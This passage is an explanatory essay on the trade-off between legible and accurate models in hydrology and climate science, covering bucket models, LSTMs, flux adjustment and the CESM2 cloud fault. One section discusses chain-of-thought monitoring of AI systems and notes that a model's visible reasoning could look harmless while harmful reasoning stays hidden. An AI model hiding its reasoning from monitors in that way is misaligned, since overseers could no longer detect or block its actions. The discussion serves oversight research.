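# Legible versus accurate models in hydrology and climate science, and what the record implies for monitorable AI

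## How river and climate models work, and what "legible" means

Hydrological models estimate how much water a river will carry, given the weather over the land that drains into it. Climate models simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice over decades or centuries to estimate how temperature, rainfall and their extremes will change. Engineers and governments rely on both for decisions that are expensive to get wrong, such as the size of a dam's spillway or the height of a sea wall. In both fields, many models consist of parts that represent something physical, such as a snowpack or a cloud. Such a model is *legible*, meaning that a trained person can understand and check its parts and internal quantities. Neural networks often match observations more closely, but they consist of thousands of numbers with no evident meaning.

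In *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence*, Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024) argue that the choice between a climate model people can understand and a more accurate one they can't should depend on the model's purpose. A model meant to store scientific understanding should be simple and explainable, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate, while a model used for calculation should be as accurate as possible, above all in conditions nobody has yet observed. They write that climate modelers have tacitly assumed for six decades that the same models do both jobs best. Developers of AI systems now face a similar choice, because they may have to give up some capability to keep a system whose reasoning people can follow.

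### A catchment as a set of stores

Hydrologists call the area of land that drains to one point on a river a catchment. A conceptual rainfall-runoff model represents it as a few linked stores, or buckets. Every store keeps a balance:

change in storage = water in − evaporation − outflow

The simplest rule makes outflow proportional to the water in the store, $S$, so that $Q = S/k$, where $k$ is a number of days. Suppose a store holds 100 mm of water (a depth spread over the whole catchment) and $k$ is 20 days. It releases 5 mm over the next day. If 8 mm of rain falls and 2 mm evaporates, the store ends the day at 101 mm. Without rain, the outflow shrinks day by day, much as a river's flow does in a dry spell.

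Working models link several such stores. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) describes one with five stores and eight adjustable parameters. Precipitation on cold days collects in a snow store, which melts at a rate that depends on temperature. Rain and meltwater above a threshold run into a fast-flow store, and the rest enters the soil. The soil store loses water to evaporation and passes on a fraction $(S/S_{max})^\beta$ of the incoming water, where $S$ is the amount of water in the store, $S_{max}$ is its capacity and $\beta$ is a parameter. With $\beta = 2$, a half-full soil passes on a quarter of the incoming water, and a soil at 90% of capacity passes on 81%. This curve is why a storm that a dry catchment absorbs can flood a wet one. Two slower stores, for interflow and baseflow, receive the water the soil passes on. The river's flow is the sum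 of the outflows from these two stores and the fast-flow store.

This model is a slightly altered version of HBV, a Swedish model that first ran successfully in 1972. Seibert and Bergström (2022), in *A retrospective on hydrological catchment modelling based on half a century*, recount that HBV's developers had thought it obvious that any model needed a component for water running over the surface, even where the soil was far from saturated. Observations in Scandinavian research basins did not support that, so the developers used the soil curve instead. A legible model lets people dispute a single part on physical grounds and replace it, as HBV's developers did.

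Conceptual models are a type of process-based model, which hydrologists build from equations for physical processes. The most detailed process-based models compute water movement across a fine spatial grid. Seibert and Bergström argue that these models are not automatically more physical than conceptual ones, since their equations also need averaged parameter values for each grid cell.

### Calibration and the score

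No instrument measures $k$ or $\beta$ for a whole catchment, so hydrologists find them by calibration. They run the model on past weather, compare the simulated flow with the observed flow, and keep adjusting the parameters until the fit stops improving. In the 1970s one run of HBV took about half a day, and a hydrologist would calibrate by hand in 10 to 30 runs. Because enough adjustment can turn modeling into curve fitting, the field adopted the split-sample test, which scores a model on years not used to calibrate it. Even so, many different parameter sets may fit a record about equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality.

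The usual score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the model's squared errors with those of a very lazy rival, a forecast of the average flow every day:

$$NSE = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_{sim}(t) - Q_{obs}(t))^2}{\sum_t (Q_{obs}(t) - \overline{Q}_{obs})^2}$$

Here $Q_{sim}$ is the simulated flow, $Q_{obs}$ the observed flow and $\overline{Q}_{obs}$ the observed mean. Take four days with a mean observed flow of 5:

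| Day | Observed | Simulated | Squared error of the model | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 26 |

The score is 1 − 5/26, or 0.81. Scores are 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that is only as accurate as the mean, and they have no lower limit.

Squaring the errors gives peak flows most of the weight. In the same four days, a model that halved the lowest flow and got the rest right would score 0.96, while one that halved only the peak would score 0.22. Predicting the mean flow is also a much easier benchmark to beat on some rivers than on others. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, showed how large this effect can be by adding a constant error to real flow records. In a catchment with very variable flow, the error nearly doubled the total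 volume of water, yet the NSE was still 0.96. In a steadier catchment, a smaller error raised the volume by 39% and gave an NSE of −0.95. A difference in NSE between two models on the same rivers is therefore much more informative than a single NSE quoted without the river.

### The LSTM

The neural network that hydrologists most often use for river flow is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018), in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, tested it on 241 American catchments. To predict one day's flow, their network takes in 365 days of weather, one day at a time: precipitation, highest and lowest temperature, solar radiation and vapor pressure. From day to day it carries forward a list of numbers, the cell state, and updates each of them by the rule

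$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value $c_{t-1}$ the cell keeps. The network computes a candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$ from the day's weather and its own previous output, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of that candidate the cell adds. For example, if the old value is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate 0.4, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. An output gate then controls how much of the cell state reaches the final calculation of flow.

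Kratzert and colleagues point out that this resembles a bucket model, with cells as stores and gates as the rules for filling, draining and outflow, but the resemblance is loose. The equations don't enforce conservation of water, and the output gate passes on a cell's value without emptying the cell. The gates also change every day, whereas a conceptual model usually keeps its parameters fixed. With two layers of 20 cells, the network has about 5,400 adjustable weights, while the five-store model has eight parameters.

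Training, the machine-learning counterpart of calibration, starts those weights at random values. A program calculates how the error in predicted flow would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole record many times. Anything the finished network contains about snow or soil is there because it reduced that error.

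### Climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid. The US government explainer *Climate Models* describes how a computer solves equations for fluid motion and energy transfer in each cell, passes the results to neighboring cells, and advances one time step. The model calculates anything larger than a cell from the conservation of energy, mass and momentum.

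Clouds are smaller than a climate model's grid cells, which are about 100 km across in LMD's *How does a climate model work?*, an account from a French meteorology laboratory. For such small processes, modelers write a parameterization, a formula that stands in for the process. For clouds, these formulas estimate how much of the vapor in a cell condenses, what share of that falls as rain, and what share of the rain evaporates on the way down. GFDL's *Climate Modeling*, from an American government laboratory, notes that physical principles guide these formulas, which also incorporate observations. Modelers adjust the uncertain numbers until the simulated climate resembles the real one, which they call tuning and hydrologists would call calibration. *Are general circulation models obsolete?* lists this tuning among the limitations critics raise most often.

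The approximate parts matter a great deal. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes the planet's energy flows by about 4 watts per square meter, according to Schneider and colleagues, while models typically err by on the order of 10 in the energy flows at the top of the atmosphere. A climate model is unevenly legible because it uses well-established physics at the large scale but partly fitted formulas for clouds, on which much of the answer depends.

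Modelers test the result by hindcasting. They start the model in, say, 1850, supply the known history of sunlight, volcanoes and greenhouse gases, and compare the output with what happened. *Climate Models* states that a model that does well at this is "assumed to be valid" for the future. Schneider and colleagues do not accept that inference, and they are right. A warmer world is *out-of-distribution*, meaning outside the range or pattern of the data used to fit the model, and a model can match the past closely because of adjustments that work only for the past.

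River models have the same problem. Since 1990 Swedish engineers have sized dam spillways using simulated floods from the HBV model, which are often more than twice as large as any on record. Seibert and Bergström say that nobody would have accepted such an extrapolation in the model's early years, and that confidence came from its success in more and more basins and climates. That success is real evidence, but no recorded flood in those rivers was large enough to test the extrapolation.

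Some modelers hope to get both legibility and accuracy from a hybrid model, which joins a neural network to a process-based structure. In one common design for rivers, an LSTM resets the parameters of a bucket model each day, and the buckets then route the water. For climate models, Schneider and colleagues recommend placing learned formulas inside parameterizations that still obey the conservation laws.

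### What "legible" can mean

Arguments about these models often run several properties together under words like "interpretable" and "physically based". Four of them need separate names:

- *Readable structure*: a trained person can look at the parts and say what each one does.
- *Conservation*: water, energy or mass inside the model adds up.
- *Checkable internals*: quantities inside the model, such as soil moisture, can be compared with measurements.
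- *Foreseeable failure*: an observer can tell when the model is about to go wrong.

A model can have one of these without the others. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues built a deliberately absurd bucket model in which rain enters the deep baseflow store first and reaches the soil last. Its structure is perfectly readable, which is how a hydrologist can see that it is wrong, and it conserves water. When an LSTM set its parameters, the level in its soil store still had a median correlation of 0.85 with soil-moisture estimates from ERA5-Land, a global dataset. The sensible structure managed 0.86. The likely reason is that rain and evaporation drive soil moisture under almost any arrangement of buckets, so a good match says little about whether the arrangement is right. (ERA5-Land is itself the output of a land-surface model, which makes the check weaker still.)

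By contrast, an earlier experiment by Lees and colleagues recovered soil moisture from an LSTM with no readable structure and no conservation. A small added model, called a probe, translated the network's cell states into soil moisture with a correlation of 0.90. Kratzert and colleagues had already found a single cell that rose when the temperature dropped below freezing and emptied in the spring thaw, although nobody had trained the network on snow. They showed this for one cell in one catchment and called the analysis preliminary. Unlike a bucket, a probe must be trained on measurements of the quantity in question. Checking a bucket is still awkward, because a field instrument measures soil moisture at a point, while the store represents an average over a catchment. This is partly why Seibert and Bergström claim only that HBV's internal quantities agree "reasonably well" with observations.

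Conservation guarantees less than it seems to. Climate models need it because tiny imbalances accumulate over some ten million time steps and make the simulated climate drift. Some older models stayed realistic only with flux adjustments, which are artificial flows of heat or water between ocean and atmosphere. But in a river model, strict conservation carries errors in the rainfall data through to the predicted flow, whereas an LSTM is free to correct for them. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When physics gets in the way*, that the network in a hybrid can set parameters so that a store has almost no effect. The model's diagram is then still readable but no longer describes what the model does.

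Foreseeable failure is the property that people most often assume comes with the others. Kratzert and colleagues compared their LSTM with the Sacramento model, a long-established conceptual model, joined to a snow routine. Other researchers had calibrated it ten times for each catchment and kept the version that best fitted the calibration years. On later years, the LSTM's lowest NSE in any catchment was −0.42, while the Sacramento model's was −20.68. The Sacramento score came from one catchment out of 241, and a hydrologist who studied the model's stores might have foreseen the failure, but the calibration procedure did not screen it out.

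### Chain of thought and monitorability

A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. Developers train many current systems, known as reasoning models, to produce long chains of thought before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a second automated system read this text and flag signs of intended misbehavior, so that people can block or review the action.

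Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this might work. On hard tasks, a model may need the text as working memory, because in the standard network design a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which is a much less dependable basis for monitoring. In both cases the text is incomplete, because some of the computation happens in the network's internal activations and never appears in words. They warn that the visible part could look harmless while the harmful reasoning stays hidden.

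Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of an AI system's behavior from its reasoning or internal states. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which is whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that a model is taking dangerous actions. It distinguishes this from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A monitor can work from an incomplete record of that reasoning, provided the part it can read includes the incriminating step. In the terms used for rivers, monitorability is closest to foreseeable failure, while fluent English in a chain of thought provides only something like readable structure.

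## Two case histories from climate modeling

In the late 1980s climate modelers made their models match the present climate much more closely through flux adjustment, which added heat and fresh water at the ocean surface that no physical process in the model supplied. Through the 1990s modelers disagreed about whether the better match justified making a model inconsistent with its own physics. The second case, the American climate model CESM2, concerns another claimed advantage of legible models, that developers can find the part responsible when a model goes wrong.

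### Drift and how modelers removed it

Modeling groups mostly developed their atmospheres and oceans separately. They tested the atmosphere over a sea surface held at observed temperatures, and the ocean under observed surface conditions. Either half can do well in such a test because the observations keep correcting it, but that correction ends when the two are joined. Suppose the atmosphere delivers 100 watts per square meter to a patch of sea, and the ocean model needs only 90 to stay at the observed temperature. The patch warms, nearby clouds and sea ice change in response, and over decades the whole model can shift to a different climate, which modelers call drift. Shackley, Risbey and colleagues (1999), in *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling*, note that drift could be larger than the greenhouse warming in the same model.

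Sausen, Barthel and Hasselmann (1988), in *Coupled ocean-atmosphere models with flux correction*, thought the drift was less serious than it looked. Errors of roughly a tenth in a model's energy flows were considered acceptable at the time, but they can shift the global temperature by 10 degrees. That could melt all the sea ice, and a model without ice predicts warming poorly. Its equations might still respond correctly to extra carbon dioxide if the model were kept near the real climate. So they proposed calculating the mismatch between the ocean and atmosphere models in advance and canceling it with a constant.

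The American laboratory GFDL applied the idea in four steps, as Shackley and colleagues describe:

1. Run the atmosphere alone over observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice until it settles. Average the heat and moisture it exchanges with the surface over the last 10 years, for each place and season.
2. Run the ocean alone while pulling its surface temperature and salinity toward observed values. Average the heat and moisture needed to keep them there over the last 500 years.
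3. Subtract one set of flows from the other.
4. Join the models, and add that difference at the surface in every year of every run.

The adjustment varies with place and season but not from year to year, and it is the same whether or not the run includes extra carbon dioxide. The defense of the method is that modelers measure warming by subtracting a run without extra carbon dioxide from a run with it, so an adjustment that is the same in both should cancel out.

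Sausen and colleagues tried this on a toy climate with only two temperatures, 286 K for the air and 288 K for the ocean, and with sea ice that disappears as the ocean warms from 290 to 295 K. They made a "perfect" version and an imperfect one whose rates of heat loss were wrong by about 1% in the air and 2% in the ocean. The imperfect air and ocean models each came within 0.2 K of the right temperature when tested separately, but drifted by almost 10 K when joined.

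The adjustment that prevents this drift is easy to compute. On its own, the ocean half settles 0.20 K too warm. Heat passes from ocean to air at 10 W/m² for each degree of difference between them, so once the halves are joined, the atmosphere would receive 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 W/m² more than it did in its own test. Subtracting that 2.0 W/m² from the atmosphere, and 1.2 W/m² from the ocean by a similar calculation, removes the drift.

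Then they imitated a stronger greenhouse effect by making the air lose heat 2% less readily:

| Version of the toy climate | Warming of the air (K) |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.08 |
| Imperfect, with flux adjustment | 9.18 |
| Imperfect, without it | 3.53 |
| Imperfect, pulled constantly toward observations | 0.17 |

The unadjusted version warmed too little because it had already lost its ice while drifting. Constantly pulling the temperatures toward observations also stopped the drift, but it suppressed the warming. In a fuller test with a global ocean model, the surface cooled by 4.1 K over a century without adjustment, while temperatures changed by less than 0.01 K with adjustment.

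These are good results, but the toy climate was a favorable case. The imperfect version's errors greatly changed where it settled but hardly changed how strongly it responded. A modeler with a real climate model has no perfect version to compare it with, so can't know that its errors are harmless in the same way.

### A perfect present and two different futures

A simpler example shows what happens when they are not. Treat the whole planet as one box at temperature $T$. Left alone, a model of the box settles at some temperature $T_m$, and at any other temperature it gains heat at the rate

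$$N = \lambda\,(T_m - T)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the feedback strength, the extra heat the box loses for each degree it warms. Suppose the observed temperature is 15 °C. The modeler computes the heat gain at 15 °C and cancels it with a constant:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength (W/m² per degree) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Temperature without adjustment | 17 °C | 12 °C |
| Heat gain at 15 °C (W/m²) | +2.4 | −5.4 |
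| Flux adjustment (W/m²) | −2.4 | +5.4 |
| Temperature with adjustment | 15 °C | 15 °C |
| Warming under an extra 3.7 W/m² | 3.1 °C | 2.1 °C |

With the adjustment in place, the heat gain in both models is $-\lambda\,(T - 15)$, so both reproduce today's temperature perfectly. An extra 3.7 W/m², roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, then warms each by $3.7/\lambda$. That is 3.1 degrees in one and 2.1 in the other. The constant has dropped out, as Sausen and colleagues promised, but the wrong value of $\lambda$ is still there, and the match to today's temperature gives no hint of which model has it. Nor does the size of the adjustment. Model B needs the larger one, and its feedback could still be the correct one. (Hydrologists would call this a case of equifinality.)

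Marotzke and Stone made the same point in 1995 with a simple coupled model, in which adjusted fluxes gave the right average climate but the wrong response to change. Shackley and colleagues object that the original argument for the method assumed small errors, but in practice the adjustments were about as large as the fluxes they corrected. They add that the observed climate was already warming, so an adjustment that removes all drift from the model's present climate also removes some change that should be there.

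Gregory and Mitchell (1997) ran the cleanest test on a full climate model in *The climate response to CO2 of the Hadley Centre coupled AOGCM*. They ran a British model with and without flux adjustment while carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. The unadjusted model warmed about 30% less, but the geographical pattern was similar, so the adjustment affected the amount of warming without grossly distorting the result. They attributed the smaller warming to an ocean that carried heat downward more effectively and to a somewhat lower climate sensitivity.

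### Why modelers moved away from it

In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, confirmed in *Coupled Climate Models* that adjusted models had smaller errors in sea-surface temperature. This was because modelers had chosen the adjustments to minimize those errors. The adjustments were often as large as the model's own annual mean fluxes, and the approach "inherently disguises sources of systematic error". The IPCC did not treat the 30% difference as proof against the method, because errors in the unadjusted run might equally have caused it. The Hadley Centre had designed the model used in that comparison to run with adjustment.

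By then several groups had models that stayed stable without flux adjustment. In the Hadley Centre's next model, HadCM3, errors in sea-surface temperature were generally below 2 °C, though larger in the North Pacific, the eastern tropical oceans and the Southern Ocean. The IPCC reported that modelers considered the surface climates of several such models "good enough and stable enough" for projections.

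So climate modelers did accept a worse match to observations in exchange for a physically consistent model, but only up to a point. In the mid-1990s unadjusted models still produced an unrealistic Atlantic circulation, and many groups kept adjusting until better atmosphere and ocean components made the loss of accuracy tolerable. There was also a reasonable physical argument for adjusting. Melting sea ice amplifies warming, so a model that had the right amount of ice because of adjustments might predict warming better than an unadjusted model with too little.

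Removing the adjustment still left some arbitrary numbers in the models. The IPCC says that unadjusted models are self-consistent if their parameter values are physically justifiable, but concedes that physics constrains some of those values only very loosely. A modeling group could drop the openly artificial heat flow and get part of the same effect by tuning its model's cloud parameters, which an outsider would find much harder to detect.

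### Purists, pragmatists and politics

Shackley and colleagues counted 17 coupled models in the mid-1990s, seven of which used flux adjustment. In 1995 they sent climate scientists a briefing note and eight questions to find out why some groups adjusted and others didn't. They relied mainly on 19 replies, supplemented by interviews. The respondents largely agreed on the arguments for and against flux adjustment, and nearly all of them said they would rather not have to use it. They disagreed about the standard a model had to meet before anyone should use it to predict climate change.

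The survey calls one group "purists". They mostly wanted to understand and improve models, and for them the errors were the interesting part. One modeler pointed out that a flux adjustment easily makes up for missing low clouds, but every experiment then rests on the unstated assumption that low clouds never change. The modeler called the adjustment "a good way to delay the moment we will have to face this issue".

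The "pragmatists" used existing models to study climate change, often for governments. One said that an advisory group couldn't tell ministers to wait until the models were free of adjustments. This modeler distinguished science that avoids accepting false theories from science that also considers the harm of rejecting a true theory because the evidence for it hasn't yet reached 95% confidence. Another argued that refusing to use imperfect models would mean estimating climate change with cruder methods. These are serious arguments, and they apply whenever a decision can't wait for a better model.

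Modelers also used adjustment because it removed much of the work of tuning. At a center that did not adjust, tuning the coupled model took more than a year, because each change required a run of at least five simulated years before anyone could judge it.

The institution a modeler worked for also influenced the choice to use flux adjustment. Shackley and colleagues described four modeling centers. Three used flux adjustment, and all three aimed to produce climate projections useful to policy makers. The fourth mainly served academic researchers and didn't use it. At two of the adjusting centers, a dominant group leader probably made the decision. The choice therefore depended partly on reasoning and partly on whom a center served and who ran it.

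Politics had a clearer effect on what modelers told outsiders than on the models themselves. At an IPCC meeting in Madrid in late 1995, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, asked for a box on flux adjustment in the technical summary. The scientists present argued that a box would exaggerate the importance of flux adjustment, and they won. Over about 18 months, one modeling center described the adjustments to outsiders as a minor technical matter while discussing the problems openly in internal documents. Several survey respondents feared that opponents of climate policy would exploit the subject, and some objected to the survey itself.

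Shackley and three colleagues had no direct evidence that the wishes of policy makers led anyone to adopt the method, and they label that part of their account as speculation. One modeler did say it was "more politically pleasing" to show adjusted results, because the model then looked like the observations. But the survey covered 19 people, and two of the four researchers were climatologists already worried about the method, so it can't establish that policy makers' wishes influenced the method's adoption.

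The survey also allows a rough check on two predictions. Almost all the modelers who answered the question expected finer grids to reduce the need for adjustment. But an early British model with a finer grid still needed adjustments about as large as the fluxes themselves in many regions, and the IPCC later attributed the reduced need for adjustment to better heat balances in the atmosphere and ocean models. The purists' fear that adjustment would delay improvement also looks too strong. The Hadley Centre had used flux adjustment in its previous model, and its HadCM3 was one of the first models to keep surface temperatures stable for several simulated centuries without it.

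By the time of the IPCC's *Flux Adjustments and Initialisation* (2007), more groups had developed models without flux adjustment, although they still had to check for drift. Flux adjustment survives in narrower uses. In *Tropical Pacific Climate and ENSO*, Wittenberg, Vecchi and colleagues (2017) applied it to FLOR, a GFDL model that contributes to seasonal forecasts. They corrected the model's average sea-surface temperature, surface winds and salinity toward observations. This improved the strength of the simulated El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its timing within the year, but its cycle remained too short, and some other features did not improve or got worse.

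The exercise also revealed that the warm upper layer of FLOR's equatorial Pacific was too deep. In the ordinary model, winds that pushed too much water away from the equator had concealed this error. Wittenberg and colleagues could separate the two errors because they knew what adjustment they had added and could compare the model with and without it. In the 1990s, the same kind of adjustment had concealed errors because modelers left it switched on and looked only at the corrected climate.

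### Finding the part that is wrong

Accuracy and physical consistency are not the only reasons to trust a model. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that climate models earned trust partly because scientists could sometimes attribute their successes and failures to particular parts. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

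- *Instrumental*: knowing how well the model performed on a test.
- *Statistical*: knowing which inputs its outputs depend on, for example from a map of the regions that most influence a neural network's forecast.
- *Component-level*: knowing which part of the model produced a result.

Most methods for explaining neural networks provide statistical understanding. They can show that a forecast depends on temperatures in the North Atlantic, but not how the network gets from those temperatures to the forecast. Component-level understanding is more useful to a developer, who can use it to identify what to repair.

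In 1995, Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry to balance the surface heat flows in several atmosphere models. In the Southern Hemisphere, some of the calculated heat transport was toward the equator, which is the wrong direction. They suspected the clouds, since the models were known to differ in how clouds affected radiation. When they replaced the simulated cloud effects with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed toward the pole. A statistical method could have shown that clouds and ocean heat transport were related, but the replacement showed that the simulated cloud effects were responsible for the error, and physics explained why.

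The other successes were repairs to individual parts of models. Around 2001 modelers could not say whether clouds would amplify or reduce warming, partly because they simulated low, flat stratocumulus clouds badly. Grenier and Bretherton rewrote the formula for turbulence in the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Their version handled mixing more accurately at the top of the cloud, where temperature and humidity change abruptly, and let cooling there stir the air below. Similar schemes went into many models and improved their stratocumulus. By 2021 the IPCC had high confidence that changes in clouds would add to warming, and O'Loughlin and colleagues credit the improved formulas with part of that change. They also report that better data on how water vapor absorbs and emits heat led to a new radiation scheme in the US Community Atmosphere Model and a substantially better simulated climate.

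### CESM2 and the ice age

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2) is the most detailed test of this argument. Its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming a model eventually produces when carbon dioxide doubles, was above 5 °C, compared with 2 to 4 °C in earlier versions. If that value were correct, future warming would be considerably greater than people had expected.

Recent observations gave little reason to reject CESM2, which reproduced 20th-century warming well and had more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean than its predecessor. The problem appeared when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Evidence from that period indicates that the world was 4.4 to 6.8 °C colder than before industrialization, but CESM2 simulated a much colder climate than that.

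Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*. They replaced CESM2's new cloud schemes one at a time with those from the previous version, and reran the ice age simulation each time. Then they examined the most likely cause, the microphysics, which is the set of formulas for how droplets and ice crystals form, grow and fall.

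| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| All old cloud schemes | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Old ice-formation scheme only | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Old microphysics only | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old turbulence scheme only | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Cap on ice crystals removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Shorter time step in the microphysics | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Cap removed and shorter time step | 6.4 | 4.0 |

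(These runs used a coarser grid, and the sensitivities come from a simplified ocean, which gives higher values than the full model.)

The most important fault was a limit in the code on the number of ice crystals in a cloud; the turbulence scheme was not at fault. Developers had introduced the limit to restrain an older ice-formation scheme. When they installed a new scheme, they didn't update the limit to count the crystals that the new scheme produced. New ice could therefore add to a cloud's ice mass without adding to the number of crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out. Removing the limit made the simulated ice age more realistic but left some clouds with about ten times too many crystals. Cutting the time step of the microphysics from 600 to 75 seconds reduced the number.

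The final version, with minor tuning, had a climate sensitivity of 3.9 °C, compared with 5.3 °C for standard CESM2 by the same method. Its simulated ice age was still slightly too cold. This is a success for a model built from parts, because the researchers located a software fault with large consequences, explained physically why it mattered, and removed it while keeping the newer schemes.

The two versions matched the warming since 1850 about equally well, even though their sensitivities differed by 1.4 °C. Pollution particles cool the planet by brightening clouds, and this effect was about 20% weaker in the corrected version, which probably offset its weaker greenhouse warming. Simulating the ice age did distinguish the two versions, because the climate change was much larger and the modelers had not tuned CESM2 to reproduce that change.

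### When errors cancel

The table contains a difficulty for anyone who wants to assign blame to one part. Going from all the old cloud schemes to the standard version raises the sensitivity by 2.4 °C. Putting back only the old ice-formation scheme removes 2.3 °C of that. Putting back only the old microphysics removes 1.8 °C. Together the two account for about 170% of the increase. Shares of blame can add up to more than the whole only if the parts interact, and here they did, since the outdated limit mattered because of the new ice scheme it was restraining. (The researchers did not retune the model after each replacement, so some of the differences may come from changes in its starting climate, although they judged that effect small.)

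The philosophers of science Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) had predicted this kind of trouble in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*. They argue that a test of a complex climate model is a test of the whole model, which makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to understand the model by analyzing its parts. They describe climate models as having "fuzzy modularity", meaning that the code's separate modules affect one another continually while the model runs, so nobody can work out the result by studying each module and adding up what it does.

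Tuning makes this worse because modelers tune for the fit of the whole model, so two errors can cancel. Suppose a model's clouds reflect 5 W/m² too much sunlight and its air traps 5 W/m² too much heat. The energy balance comes out right. If a team repairs only the clouds, the balance will be off by 5 W/m², and anyone who judges the repair by the model's overall fit will reject it. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen et al., 2017) calls tuning a fundamental aspect of climate modeling that modelers should document more systematically.

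Modelers knew this from experience. Shackley and colleagues report that the parts of a climate model are adjusted to one another, and that changing only one often makes the model worse. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, concludes that tuning and improvised fixes weaken the separation between parts, and that modelers can't entirely avoid either. On this view, a model may gradually become less legible as modelers improve its fit, even though its diagram stays the same.

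O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do diagnose errors despite their models' complexity, and suggests they have a working knowledge of the models that they can't fully put into words. He recommends that they state in advance which errors they expect and keep a shared list of known ones. O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that modularity is fuzzy and claim only that component-level understanding comes in degrees.

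CESM2 supports this more modest claim. "Impossible" is too strong, because Zhu and colleagues did find the fault, but they had help that modelers often lack. They could swap parts between CESM2 and an earlier version that behaved differently, and they could check the results against an ice age. Without the ice age, the fault would have been much harder to notice, since the errors canceled in the observations modelers normally use.

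Later work also makes the correction look less complete. *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (2023) compares the standard and corrected versions of the atmosphere model. The correction reduced the amount by which clouds amplify warming from 0.56 to 0.36 W/m² per degree, but an unusually large contribution from high clouds remained.

*On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* finds that weaker ice formation in CESM2, due partly to a fault in the model, had made the mixture of ice and liquid in its clouds more realistic. When researchers used satellite data to constrain the clouds, several treatments of ice formation all produced strong amplification of warming, as in standard CESM2. But Zhu and colleagues report that their corrected version matches the satellite pattern of liquid clouds better, with a correlation of 0.86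 against 0.76. Researchers agree that cloud ice strongly affects the model's sensitivity. They are less certain how much of the extra sensitivity was a mistake, even after tracing an error to a specific part of the model.

This kind of tracing can also work when the parts don't represent anything physical. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a neural network for weather forecasting that became unstable in forecasts longer than about 10 days. Its developers suspected one mathematical step, which treated the globe as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join, and so went wrong at the poles. They replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, and the network ran stably for up to a year. Other researchers found groups of artificial neurons that produced trees or doors in a network that generates images, and could remove these objects by switching the groups off. The weather network's developers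 had designed the faulty step themselves, whereas the groups of neurons had formed during training and researchers had to find them. Both examples weaken the assumption that only a process-based model can be repaired part by part, although neither shows that people can routinely repair neural networks this way.

### How far case histories go

A single well-documented case is enough to refute a universal claim. Gregory and Mitchell's experiment showed that flux adjustments can affect a model's predictions. The CESM2 case showed that a model can match the 20th-century climate well and still have the wrong climate sensitivity, and that errors in a climate model can sometimes be traced.

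Cases are much weaker evidence about how often something happens. O'Loughlin and colleagues chose their examples to show successful diagnosis, and they don't report how many attempts failed. Failed attempts rarely make good papers, so the published record probably makes climate models look easier to diagnose than they are. Without data on the failures, nobody can calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up to trace errors this way.

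The effect of abandoning flux adjustment is also hard to isolate. Climate models improved while modelers were abandoning it, but so did computers and observations, and no comparable group of modelers kept the method in general use for another 20 years. The history is consistent with the decision having been right, but it doesn't show how much worse the predictions would have been without it.

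## What modelers and forecasting services adopted in practice

Publication records cover far more modeling decisions than a few case histories can. In hydrology, they show that habit strongly influenced which legible models people chose. They are weaker evidence about decisions not to use neural networks, because for a long time these networks were hardly more accurate than the models they would have replaced.

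### Which model a hydrologist uses

Addor and Melsen (2019), in *Legacy, rather than adequacy, drives the selection of hydrological models*, tested two explanations for how hydrologists choose a model. If they choose it because it suits the job, the choice should depend on the landscape and the purpose of the study. If they choose it out of experience, convenience and habit, the choice should depend on where they work.

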